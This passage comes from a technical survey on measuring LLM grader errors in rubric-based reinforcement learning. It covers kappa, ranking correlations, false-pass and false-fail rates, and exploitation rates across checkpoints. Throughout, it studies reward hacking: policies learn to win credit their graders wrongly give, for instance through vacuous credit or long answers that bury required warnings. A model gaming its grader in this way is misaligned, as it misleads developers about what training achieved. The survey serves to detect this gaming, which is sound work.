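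Averaging a correlation over prompts causes a different problem, because the correlation is undefined when the grader or the expert gives every response to a prompt the same score. Evaluators usually drop those prompts, and Deutsch and colleagues found that this could reverse a ranking. The translation scorer MaTESe had an average correlation of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X at 0.270, but its average covered only 773 source sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773, Metric-X averaged 0.296.

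They also showed that rounding Metric-X's scores into a few broad bands greatly raised its average correlation, because the harder sentences became ties and dropped out of the average. A rubric grader could raise its average correlation in the same way by passing every response to the prompts where it can't tell good from bad. As the pass rate rises, more groups drop out even if the grader marks as before, so the average at a late checkpoint covers a different and smaller set of prompts.

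The way ties are handled can also decide the result of an experiment. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) studies "cooling" a judge, which means making its sampled verdicts less random. Cooling produced more ties in the combined votes of one model, Qwen, and changing only the tie rule moved the estimated effect of cooling on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. Pairwise accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the tie rule and the tie rate.

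### Correlation over a narrower range of quality

Even without ties, responses that are closer in quality are harder to rank. Statisticians call the resulting fall in correlation range restriction. If the spread of true quality shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its former size while the grader's errors stay the same size, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.80 would drop to 0.55 if the spread halved. For a pass/fail criterion, raising the pass rate from 50 to 95 percent cuts the spread of the expert's labels to 44 percent of what it was. Under the formula, the running grader's correlation would then fall from 0.76 to 0.45. It actually falls to 0.58, because the grader's false passes also become rarer.

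Researchers in machine translation met this problem as their systems improved. The organizers of the 2019 metrics competition found that automatic scores correlated less well with human scores when they compared only the strongest translation systems, and in some comparisons the correlation became negative. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn argued in 2020 that small sets of systems give unstable correlations whatever the quality of the systems, and that a few very bad systems can make a scorer look better than it is. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the second point with an invented dataset. With one extreme case added, Pearson's correlation is 0.99, but Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores, is 0.82.

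Late in training, most of a policy's responses are strong, so the grader has to compare responses of similar quality, and its within-prompt correlation can fall. Advocates of this metric can fairly argue that the policy has to learn from these close comparisons, so a low correlation accurately describes its training signal. But the correlation can't show whether the grader has become worse, and comparing it with the correlation from an early checkpoint would mislead a developer in the same way as comparing kappas from the two checkpoints.

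### Whether ranking accuracy predicts training results

The best test of a ranking metric is whether graders that score higher on it produce better policies. Most experiments on this use reward models, which score whole responses, rather than rubric graders. Their results support ranking metrics much more strongly for best-of-n selection than for reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven test suites. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even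 if the reward model had a top score.

Other benchmarks have also predicted PPO results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its ranking of reward models and the ranking of the policies trained with them. The correlations for two older benchmarks were 0.03 and 0.14.

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the differences between rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward. As the variance of the rewards falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give rewards whose variance is close to zero.

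The researchers tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. Five trained reward models correctly ordered 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's responses. The researchers made a sixth with perfect accuracy by taking the true reward and moving its scores closer together without changing their order. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and the policy improved significantly more slowly when trained with it.

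| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the true improvement after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from other models | −0.51 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations depend heavily on that artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. They also found that inaccurate reward models eventually stopped helping and could make the policy worse if training continued. Unlike GRPO, their main algorithm, RLOO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. That division would undo a uniform shrinking of the scores within a group, but no rescaling can recover a difference when every response has the same reward.

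High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in its own scores but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. At a 95 percent pass rate, two thirds of the variance in the running example's verdicts comes from the grader's mistakes. A developer would need to know how much of the variance reflects differences in the expert's labels.

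Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained the same policy with two graders of nearly the same accuracy and got opposite results. The graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, both write out their reasons before choosing the better response, and they scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

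On one benchmark, 59 percent of the correct choices by the grader RRM-32B rested on reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40 percent for the grader Qwen3-14B. Over a small set of reward models, the correlation between accuracy and the policies' results was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if its reasons also matched, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96.

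Range restriction probably explains part of that contrast. Accuracy on the benchmark that the researchers plotted varied only from 73 to 76 percent, too narrow a range for any strong correlation with training results to show reliably, while the stricter score varied much more. The stricter score also depends on explanations written by another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers had trained some of the reward models in the set to match such explanations. Still, the pair with equal accuracy is good evidence that a policy can exploit flaws that a fixed set of comparisons doesn't expose.

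Shang and colleagues tried to fix ranking accuracy with a "harm-aware" version that ignores mistakes that should do little damage. Suppose the grader ranks a worse response above a better one, but both score below the policy's average. Training discourages both, so the mistake may not matter much, and the metric doesn't penalize it. In the fever example, the average reward is 0.74, so swapping the rewards of B (0.66) and D (0.41) wouldn't count as an error.

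Researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and repeated every run three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting the comparisons by how likely the policy was to produce each response didn't consistently help.

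The adjustment is also likely to work less well for rubric graders at high pass rates. When most responses meet every criterion, the average reward is near the maximum, and a single false fail can push a perfect response below the average. If the grader ranks that response under a worse one that is also below average, harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the mistake, even though the update makes one of the best responses in the group less likely. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their reason for ignoring such errors doesn't hold for responses with the highest true reward, and late in training the policy produces mostly such responses.

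## The case for counting the wrong rewards themselves

Even a harm-aware ranking score reduces a grader's mistakes to one number. Some researchers would rather describe how many wrong rewards the current policy receives, whether they are too high or too low, and which responses get them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, recommend judging a grader by its error rates together with the differences in reward it creates within a group. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They ask researchers to report both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

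### The mix of errors at different pass rates

The table follows 10,000 verdicts by the running grader, whose error rates stay the same throughout.

| | π = 50% | π = 80% | π = 95% | π = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| False fails | 250 | 400 | 475 | 495 |
| Share of errors that are false passes | 80% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| Pass verdicts that are right | 83% | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |
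| Fail verdicts that are right | 94% | 80% | 46% | 14% |
| Grader's pass rate minus true pass rate, in points | +7.5 | 0 | −3.8 | −4.8 |

As the pass rate rises from 50 to 95 percent, the share of the grader's errors that are false fails rises from 20 to 83 percent, because there are fewer bad responses to pass and more good ones to fail. The share of fail verdicts that are correct drops from 94 to 46 percent, while the share of pass verdicts that are correct rises from 83 to 99 percent.

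Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye ran into this problem when they trained two policies to write code, each with a different language model as grader. They tracked each grader's precision, the share of its pass verdicts that were right, on its own policy's programs. Precision also depends on how many of the programs are correct, so they could not tell how much of the difference in precision came from the graders and how much from the policies.

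The table also shows that rechecking fail verdicts becomes more worthwhile as the pass rate rises. At a 95 percent pass rate, only 875 of the 10,000 verdicts are fails, and rechecking them could correct 475 of the 575 errors. At 50 percent, a developer would have to recheck 4,250 fails to correct 250 of 1,250 errors. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a system for mathematics that consults a small language model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer, which adds 6 percent to the time per training step.

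*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses the term "exploit rate" for the share of all sampled outputs that are both rewarded and incorrect. The running grader's exploit rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent as the pass rate rises from 50 percent to 95 percent. Ray also measures the gap between average reward and correctness, shown in the last row of the table. At an 80 percent pass rate, this gap is zero even though 8 percent of verdicts are wrong, because the grader rewards incorrect outputs as often as it rejects correct ones.

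### What one wrong verdict does to a group

Suppose each response gets a single pass/fail reward, and the policy samples eight responses that all truly pass. Correct verdicts would give them equal rewards and cause no update. If the grader wrongly fails 5 percent of passing responses, the chance of at least one false fail in the group is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. Most groups with a false fail have exactly one. In such a group, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the wrongly failed response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

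Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, calculate the same advantages for a group with one failure, but they see the large penalty as useful. Their method trains on easy mathematics problems that the policy occasionally gets wrong, so that each rare failure gives a strong "do-not" signal. They use an answer checker to mark the problems. With the running example's grader instead, at a 95 percent pass rate, 54 percent of the fail verdicts would discourage a good response.

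The size of the whole update follows from a result that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove for pass/fail rewards. If $k$ of $G$ responses receive a pass, the update for that prompt is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

The bracket is the difference between the average direction that makes the passed responses more likely and the average direction that does the same for the failed ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, it is 0.50 when four responses fail and 0.33 when only one does. If the bracket is the same, a single false fail in an otherwise passing group therefore causes an update two thirds as large as an even split does.

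Variants of GRPO treat this case differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the factor is squared and a lone false fail causes an update 44 percent as large as the one from an even split. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, so it removes groups where the grader correctly passed every response but keeps those with a false fail.

Groups with mixed verdicts but no true failure become common late in training. If every response independently has a 95 percent chance of truly passing, about 52 percent of groups of eight receive mixed verdicts from the running grader, and 43 percent of those mixed groups contain no true failure. At a 99 percent pass rate, 82 percent of mixed groups contain none. False fails triggered by a particular phrasing keep pushing the policy away from that phrasing. Random ones push it in a different direction each time, which adds noise.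 *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training collapse in language-model agents, shows that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates disproportionately noisy for prompts whose rewards vary little.

Early in training, false passes can have the opposite effect on hard prompts. If all eight responses truly fail, the running grader has an 83 percent chance of passing at least one, and a lone false pass gets an advantage of +2.65.

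The error rates don't show how errors are distributed within groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye compare two ways of corrupting the rewards that both produce false-pass and false-fail rates of, say, 10 percent. In the first, a tenth of groups have all their verdicts flipped, so those groups' advantages are exactly reversed and the rest are correct. In the second, each group has a 10 percent chance that all its true passes become fails and, independently, a 10 percent chance that all its true fails become passes. In groups that contain both true passes and true fails, the advantages are correct 81 percent of the time, reversed 1 percent and zero 18 percent. Both corruptions give a Youden's J of 0.80 and an average advantage 0.80 times the correct one, but the first reverses the advantages in ten times as many groups.

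### When the reward sums many criteria

When a reward sums several criteria, an error on any one of them has less effect. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) calculates that if errors on different criteria are independent and have equal variance, $M$ equally weighted criteria divide the variance of the reward noise by $M$. Uneven weights divide it by less. For example, the fever rubric's four criteria divide it by only 3.5.

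GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can undo this reduction. Suppose all eight responses meet all 20 criteria of an equally weighted rubric, but the grader wrongly fails one response on one criterion. That response earns 0.95 and the others earn 1.00, yet its advantage is again −2.65 and theirs is +0.38.

The running grader would judge 160 pairs in that group and make about eight false fails. If three responses had no false fails, three had one, one had two and one had three, their advantages would be +1, 0, −1 and −2, respectively. Fewer responses would receive an extreme penalty, but more than 99 percent of such groups would have unequal rewards, compared with 34 percent for a single criterion.

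Summing scores across criteria helps more when responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others. With independent criteria and a 95 percent pass rate, true differences account for a third of the variance in the running grader's rewards, the same share as for a single criterion. If the true labels of any two criteria had a correlation of 0.2, a 20-criterion rubric would raise that share to 71 percent. Errors that recur across criteria, such as a grader rewarding confident wording on every criterion, would not average out.

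Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, therefore count wrong reward per response instead of per verdict. They call a pass "vacuous credit" when the information or action the criterion requires is completely missing, and they calculate how much of a response's reward comes from such passes. In the fever example, response B's false pass is vacuous credit worth 0.34, enough to reverse the sign of its advantage. Fan and Yoon found that a single award of vacuous credit could also reverse the sign of a response's advantage in groups recorded during training.

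Another test measured whether credit depends on the required content. A separate model edited 1,000 responses judged correct during training, deleting everything that satisfied one criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82.0 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 percent. When the deletion removed only generic statements, the rates were 93.1 and 95.0 percent, respectively.

Because this test creates its own failing responses, the result doesn't depend directly on the pass rate. But it isn't an ordinary false-pass rate, because the starting responses had already received the credit, possibly without deserving it, and the edited ones still discussed the right topic. GPT-4o-mini's estimated false-pass rate on Mahmoud and colleagues' medical responses was only 14 percent.

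### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues count wrong rewards among the criteria that the policy has just begun to satisfy, according to its grader. A criterion is newly credited if the grader failed it at the previous checkpoint, 25 iterations earlier, and passes it now. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

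Counting only new credits is meant to isolate what training teaches by leaving out mistakes the grader already made on the untrained policy. The reference panel consists of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three must reject a criterion for its credit to count as wrong, so the researchers regard the rate as a lower bound. Unanimous rejection matched human experts' fail labels about as well as the individual members' verdicts did, though that check used responses from older models.

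They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two domains. They measured the rate on 300 test prompts per domain.

| Domain | Exploitation rate, weak grader | Exploitation rate, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

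The rise doesn't seem to depend on the policy's size. With the weak medical grader and models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39 percent and climbed about 25 points. However, each configuration had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the rate would vary across repeated runs.

The researchers also classified all 53,447 wrong credits. In 36 percent, the grader accepted part of a requirement as the whole, for example one of two required facts. In 35 percent, it treated something implied or missing as stated. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the precise claim. The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Developers can use this breakdown to decide what to fix, for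 instance by splitting compound criteria, which they can't do with a single agreement score.

### Whether a rising rate means a worse grader

The exploitation rate can also rise just because the policy runs out of genuine improvements. The table shows how large this effect can be by comparing an interval between two checkpoints in which 5 percent of pairs genuinely improve with one in which none do. In both cases, we assume that the running grader marks the same prompts at each checkpoint, passes 50 percent at the first, and makes independent errors at the two.

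| True status of the pair | Chance of a new credit | New credits, 5-point gain | New credits, no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at both checkpoints | 0.05 × 0.95 | 2.4% of pairs | 2.4% of pairs |
| Changes from fail to pass | 0.80 × 0.95 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Fails at both checkpoints | 0.80 × 0.20 | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Share of new credits that are wrong | | 54% | 77% |

The grader is unchanged, but the rate rises by 23 points, nearly as much as it did for the weak medical grader. That policy did stop improving. Its score from the reference panel rose from 0.246 to 0.365 over the first 200 steps and was 0.360 at step 450.

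The strong-grader runs look like a good control for this. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the strong grader improved from 0.214 to 0.317 by step 300 and scored 0.316 at step 450. Its exploitation rate did not trend upward even though its progress had stalled.

But the effect might not show up with the strong grader even if it exists. The 23-point rise assumes that a pair's true status changes only through net improvement. In practice, some responses gain required content while others lose it, so genuine new credits continue after the average stops rising. If a tenth of pairs changed in each direction between checkpoints, the running grader's rate would rise only from 30 to 41 percent.

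The next table applies the same assumption to the medical runs, with error rates held fixed at the values estimated earlier from the untrained policy's responses. The pass rate starts at 25 percent, with a net gain of 2.7 points per interval. It ends at 36 percent with the weak grader and 43 percent with the strong one, with no further gain.

| Medical grader | Calculated rate, start | Calculated rate, end | Measured rate |
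|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 42% | 37% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 24% | 20% | 15–21%, no upward trend |

Both calculated rates fall slightly because the higher pass rate leaves fewer failures to credit wrongly, which outweighs the effect of stalled gains. For the strong grader, a stall at a constant pass rate would raise the figure by only about three points, too little to stand out in a range of 15 to 21 percent. The strong run alone therefore doesn't rule out the stalled-gains explanation.

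The size of the weak grader's rise in medicine is better evidence. Even if no pair's true status changed between late checkpoints, the estimated error rates would give an exploitation rate of only about 50 percent, well below the 65 percent measured. That suggests GPT-4o-mini became more likely to pass bad content as the policy changed. This could be wrong if its false passes varied much more between checkpoints than its false fails, because the calculation treats both as independent. In science, the same calculation gives 75 percent, so fixed error rates could explain the highest rate measured there.

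Mahmoud and colleagues' panel judged every criterion at each checkpoint, so its verdicts could be used to calculate a false-pass rate, which is the number of wrong credits divided by the number of criteria the panel rejected. This rate doesn't fall or rise merely because genuine gains speed up or slow down.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in another way by measuring the "overclaim fraction", the share of all criteria that the training grader credits and a stronger grader rejects. If error rates stayed fixed, this fraction would stay level when progress stalls and fall when the policy improves. They measured it every 20 steps on prompts outside the training data, along with the gap between the two graders' scores.

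In Yang and colleagues' main medical run, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell by about three points. The training grader's score kept rising, to 72 percent, and the gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't explain this, because it would only shift a curve up or down. The formula for a grader's own pass rate supports their argument. If the training grader's error rates had stayed fixed, with a J between 0 and 1, its score would have fallen along with the true pass rate, and the gap could have widened by at most about three points. They concede that the stronger grader's errors might also have changed with the policy.

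A controlled experiment can remove most of that doubt by adding a known error to the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave responses a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for the response itself. The difference between the rewards with and without the bonus is exactly the wrong reward from that feature, whatever the pass rate. They also tracked how many high-scoring responses had the feature, and dated the start of exploitation from the point where both measures crossed set thresholds. The method counts only the error that the researchers added, and not the mistakes of the language model that gives the score without the bonus.

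## Whether a grader's error rates stay fixed as the policy improves

A grader's TPR and TNR can change during training even if its model and prompt stay the same. Neither formula includes the pass rate, but each rate is an average over the responses in one sample, so it can move if training changes which responses fail and not only how many.

### Why the remaining failures may be harder to catch

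Suppose the running grader catches 95 percent of obvious failures, such as a fever answer that never mentions urgent care, and 35 percent of subtle ones, such as an answer that mentions it for the wrong symptoms. Training removes the obvious failures faster than the subtle ones.

| In 1,000 pairs | π = 50% | π = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures | 375 | 4 |
| Subtle failures | 125 | 46 |
| Failures the grader catches | 400 | 20 |
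| TNR | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The grader still catches each kind of failure at the same rate as before, but its TNR has halved. TNR would have stayed at 0.80 if both kinds of failure had decreased by the same proportion.

Reinforcement learning can also select for the failures that the grader misses. Suppose the grader always misses the same 100 of the 500 early failures, so the policy is rewarded for those but not for the other 400. If training removes 390 of the 400 and none of the 100, the pass rate reaches 89 percent and the grader catches only 10 of the 110 remaining failures, a TNR of 0.09.

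Doctors call it a spectrum effect when a test's error rates change with the mix of patients. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that a test can look excellent when researchers try it on very sick patients and healthy volunteers, but perform worse on patients with early disease and on people who have similar complaints without the disease. Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, reanalysed 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. Sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis, and the change was statistically significant in 8 of the 23. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

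The medical studies are good evidence that TPR and TNR depend on the cases, but they don't give much basis for predicting which way a grader's rates will go, because the choice of which label corresponds to "disease" is arbitrary. If it is "pass", specificity is the TNR, and the medical result matches the worry about graders. If it is "fail", the same result implies a rising TPR and no particular change in TNR.

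### Fifteen models grading one another

The best evidence on which direction error rates move comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*. The researchers had 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) answer 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language-reasoning questions, 64 times each. The same models then graded samples of one another's answers as correct or incorrect without seeing an answer key. The researchers used the key to decide which verdicts were right.

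Their design removes the pass rate as an explanation. To measure TNR, they used only problems that each of the 15 models had answered wrongly at least once, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each model. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Every model therefore contributed the same number of wrong answers to the same problems, however often it was right overall.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Since TPR can't exceed 1, this grader's J was at most 0.68 on the weaker model's answers and at most 0.17 on the stronger one's. Across the graders, TPR was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly as the answering models improved, while TNR fell in all three subject areas and for nearly every grader. TNR also fell with a 235-billion-parameter grader, with different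 grading prompts and, less sharply, with two graders that reason at length before deciding.

Zhou and colleagues think the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that slip, while a weak one contradicts itself or gets the arithmetic wrong. To check this, they had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, elementary errors and missing final answers. These surface faults became rarer as the answering models became more capable. This fits their explanation, though a more direct test would compare the models only on wrong answers without surface faults.

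Mistakes in the answer key can't account for much of the drop. If some of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers were actually right, a grader that passed them would be unfairly charged with errors. But at least three quarters of the "wrong" answers would have to be right to lower a true TNR of 0.68 to 0.17. That is hard to believe, because the researchers had rechecked rejected mathematics answers with several programs and two language models.

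The study also gives a reason for TPR to change during training. Graders often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so on hard problems they rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. Of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems, 39.1 percent contained an error in the grader's own solution. Gupta and Joshi cite false-fail rates of 49.0 percent for correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest.

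A policy might at first solve 90 percent of the easiest problems and 10 percent of the hardest, and later solve 100 and 90 percent. At those false-fail rates, and with equal numbers of the two kinds of problem, TPR would drop from 0.95 to 0.76 because a much larger share of the correct answers would be to hard problems. This calculation probably overstates the drop, since graders recognize a stronger model's correct answers slightly more easily. Still, a developer can't assume TPR will hold steady just because TNR is the rate that fell in the main experiment.

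The ranking of graders may not carry over to a later checkpoint either. GPT-4o caught more errors than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when a weak model wrote the answers, but the gap narrowed for strong models because both graders missed more errors. A developer who pays for the better grader after an early check may benefit less from it later.

Two differences limit how far the experiment's results apply to rubric training. First, it compares separate models rather than checkpoints of one run, and some differ in family as well as strength. Qwen2.5-72B may be especially likely to miss errors by Qwen3-32B because the two are related, but graders from other families show the same trend, so this can't fully explain it. Second, the graders had no reference answer, whereas a rubric grader can check an answer against the text of a criterion. If the criterion states the correct dose, a wrong dose should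 be about as easy to spot in a polished answer as in a clumsy one, but a criterion that asks for "a clear explanation" doesn't help in this way.

However, none of the 15 models had trained against the graders. Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for errors its grader misses, so TNR could drop more than it did in this experiment.

### Evidence from training runs

Gupta and Joshi searched for studies up to September 2026 and say that nobody had directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much tests on fixed outputs understate exploitable false passes. Several runs come close to measuring this.

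In *PROBE* (2026), the policy is an auditor that earns reward by leading an AI agent into breaking rules, so a "pass" is a violation that the grader confirms. One rule forbids the agent to change data without the user's confirmation. Across the checkpoints of a GRPO run, the number of violations of this rule reported by a language-model judge rose from 133 to 302. A simple program that looked for changes without confirmation found none. Two researchers also labelled a sample by hand and rejected every reported violation of this rule in it.

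All of those reports were therefore false passes by the program's standard. If each checkpoint faced the same number of test episodes, the false-pass rate more than doubled within one run. A change in the pass rate can't explain the increase, because there were no true passes at the start or the end. Checkpoints trained with DPO, a different algorithm, showed no such rise. This evidence covers only one rule, which the judge applied very poorly from the start, so the size of the increase may not be typical.

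*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares medical policies before and after rubric training, using physicians' criteria that the training left out. Two judges graded the answers, one from the same family as the training grader and the other DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first judge passed and the second failed about a quarter of the criteria before training and nearly half after. But the policy also got worse on these criteria, with its DeepSeek-V4-Pro score falling from 54.1 to 26.0, so there were many more failures that the first judge could wrongly pass.

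If the score is treated as a pass rate, the false-pass rate was about 54 percent before training (25 of 46 points). At that rate, the extra failures alone would have raised the share of wrongly passed criteria to about 40 percent. The rest of the increase suggests that the false-pass rate rose to around 65 percent after training. Because "about a quarter" and "nearly half" are rounded, the true change in that rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 20 points.

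The trained answers show how a failure can become harder to see. They were four times as long, and in one, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. A judge that checks only for the advice will find it, even though the answer still fails a criterion that requires a prominent warning.

Yang and colleagues report enough to calculate TPR and TNR, but only at step 600 of their runs. In medicine, the stronger grader passed 48.7 percent of the criteria. The training grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly passed another 41.5 percent and wrongly failed 2.5 percent, so its TPR was 0.95 and its TNR was 0.19. In science, its TNR was 0.20.

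The same grader's estimated TNR on Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained policy was 0.86 in medicine and 0.72 in science. The policies, the criteria and the reference graders all differ, so these figures can't be treated as "before" and "after". A stricter reference alone would lower the TNR. Changes within a run are better evidence that error rates shift. The gap between Yang and colleagues' two graders grew within a run by far more than fixed error rates would allow, and so did the exploitation rate in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader.

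Mahmoud and colleagues found a stable mix of mistakes in the responses that the grader wrongly credited, but this is weak evidence against the idea that failures get subtler, because they classified only the failures that the grader missed. Obvious failures would mostly be absent from that group at every checkpoint, so the mix would hardly change even if the policy stopped making them.

Given these runs, constant error rates are a poor default assumption, especially with a weak grader. None of the runs includes TPR and TNR measured against expert labels at successive checkpoints, so the usual size of the change is unknown.

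### Separating a change in the pass rate from a change in the grader's error rates

Suppose the running grader's TNR falls to 0.40 while the pass rate rises from 50 to 95 percent. The table also includes two hypothetical cases, each with only one of these changes.

| | Pass rate | TNR | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 50% | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Only the pass rate changes | 95% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
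| Only TNR changes | 50% | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| Late checkpoint, both change | 95% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Agreement rises from 0.875 to 0.92 even though the share of failures the grader misses grows from one fifth to three fifths. Kappa falls from 0.75 to 0.30, and a developer tracking it may attribute the whole drop to the grader, though the change in pass rate alone would have lowered kappa to 0.55.

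The simplest check is to calculate kappa at the new pass rate using the early checkpoint's TPR and TNR. Here the predicted kappa is 0.55 and the measured kappa is 0.30, so the shortfall of 0.25 comes from the change in TNR.

Reweighting does the same job in the other direction, by adjusting the late sample to a fixed pass rate $\pi_0$. Each pair that truly passes gets the weight $\pi_0/\pi$, and each pair that truly fails gets

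$$\frac{1-\pi_0}{1-\pi}$$

To reweight a sample from a 95 percent pass rate to 50 percent, the developer counts each true pass as 0.53 of a pair and each true fail as 10 pairs. The late kappa becomes 0.35, which the developer can fairly compare with the early 0.75. At a 50 percent pass rate, kappa equals J and agreement equals balanced accuracy, so reweighting to that rate is an indirect way of calculating J.

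The apparent damage depends on the pass rate chosen. The change in TNR lowers kappa by 0.40 at a pass rate of 50 percent, by 0.34 at 80 percent and by 0.25 at 95 percent. For the same reason, the total fall of 0.45 has no unique division between the two causes:

| Order of the changes | Fall due to the pass rate | Fall due to TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate first | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| TNR first | 0.05 | 0.40 |
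| Average of the two orders | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The choice of order depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how much higher today's kappa would be with the old error rates can use today's pass rate, which gives 0.25. The average of the two orders doesn't correspond to any situation the developer could face. To check whether the error rates changed at all, the developer can compare TPR and TNR directly, without dividing the change in kappa between causes.

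The order matters less when the changes are small. In Yang and colleagues' science experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 43.4 percent of all criteria after ordinary training, but 34.7 percent when training left out a random half of each rubric at every step. The second policy also met more criteria, 53.4 percent compared with 46.0 percent. Its better responses account for 5.9 or 5.5 points of the 8.7-point drop in wrong passes, depending on the order. Only the rest, which comes from a lower false-pass rate, reflects more accurate grading.

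Reweighting by class can't show why TNR fell. In the example with obvious and subtle failures, it would correctly show a drop from 0.80 to 0.40, although the grader caught the same share of each kind as before. If the experts also record the kind of failure, the developer can hold that mix fixed too. With three quarters of failures obvious, as at the start, TNR is 0.80 again. The drop therefore came from the change in the mix rather than a worse grader, but the current reward is no safer, since the grader still passes 60 percent of the failures the policy now produces.

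Developers can rule out a change in the grader itself by running it again on stored responses from the early checkpoint. If its verdicts have changed by more than they normally vary between runs, someone has altered the prompt or the provider has updated the model. If they haven't, the change in error rates comes from the new responses or the labels. Developers can also borrow Zhou and colleagues' design and compare one failed response per prompt from each checkpoint, using only prompts that both checkpoints sometimes fail.

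### How constant expert error can look like a worse grader

All of this assumes that the experts' labels are correct. Suppose instead that experts mislabel 3 percent of pairs at random at every checkpoint, and that the running grader's true error rates never change.

| Measured against experts with 3% random error | π = 50% | π = 80% | π = 95% | π = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expert fails that truly pass | 3% | 11% | 37% | 75% |
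| Apparent TNR (true value 0.80) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
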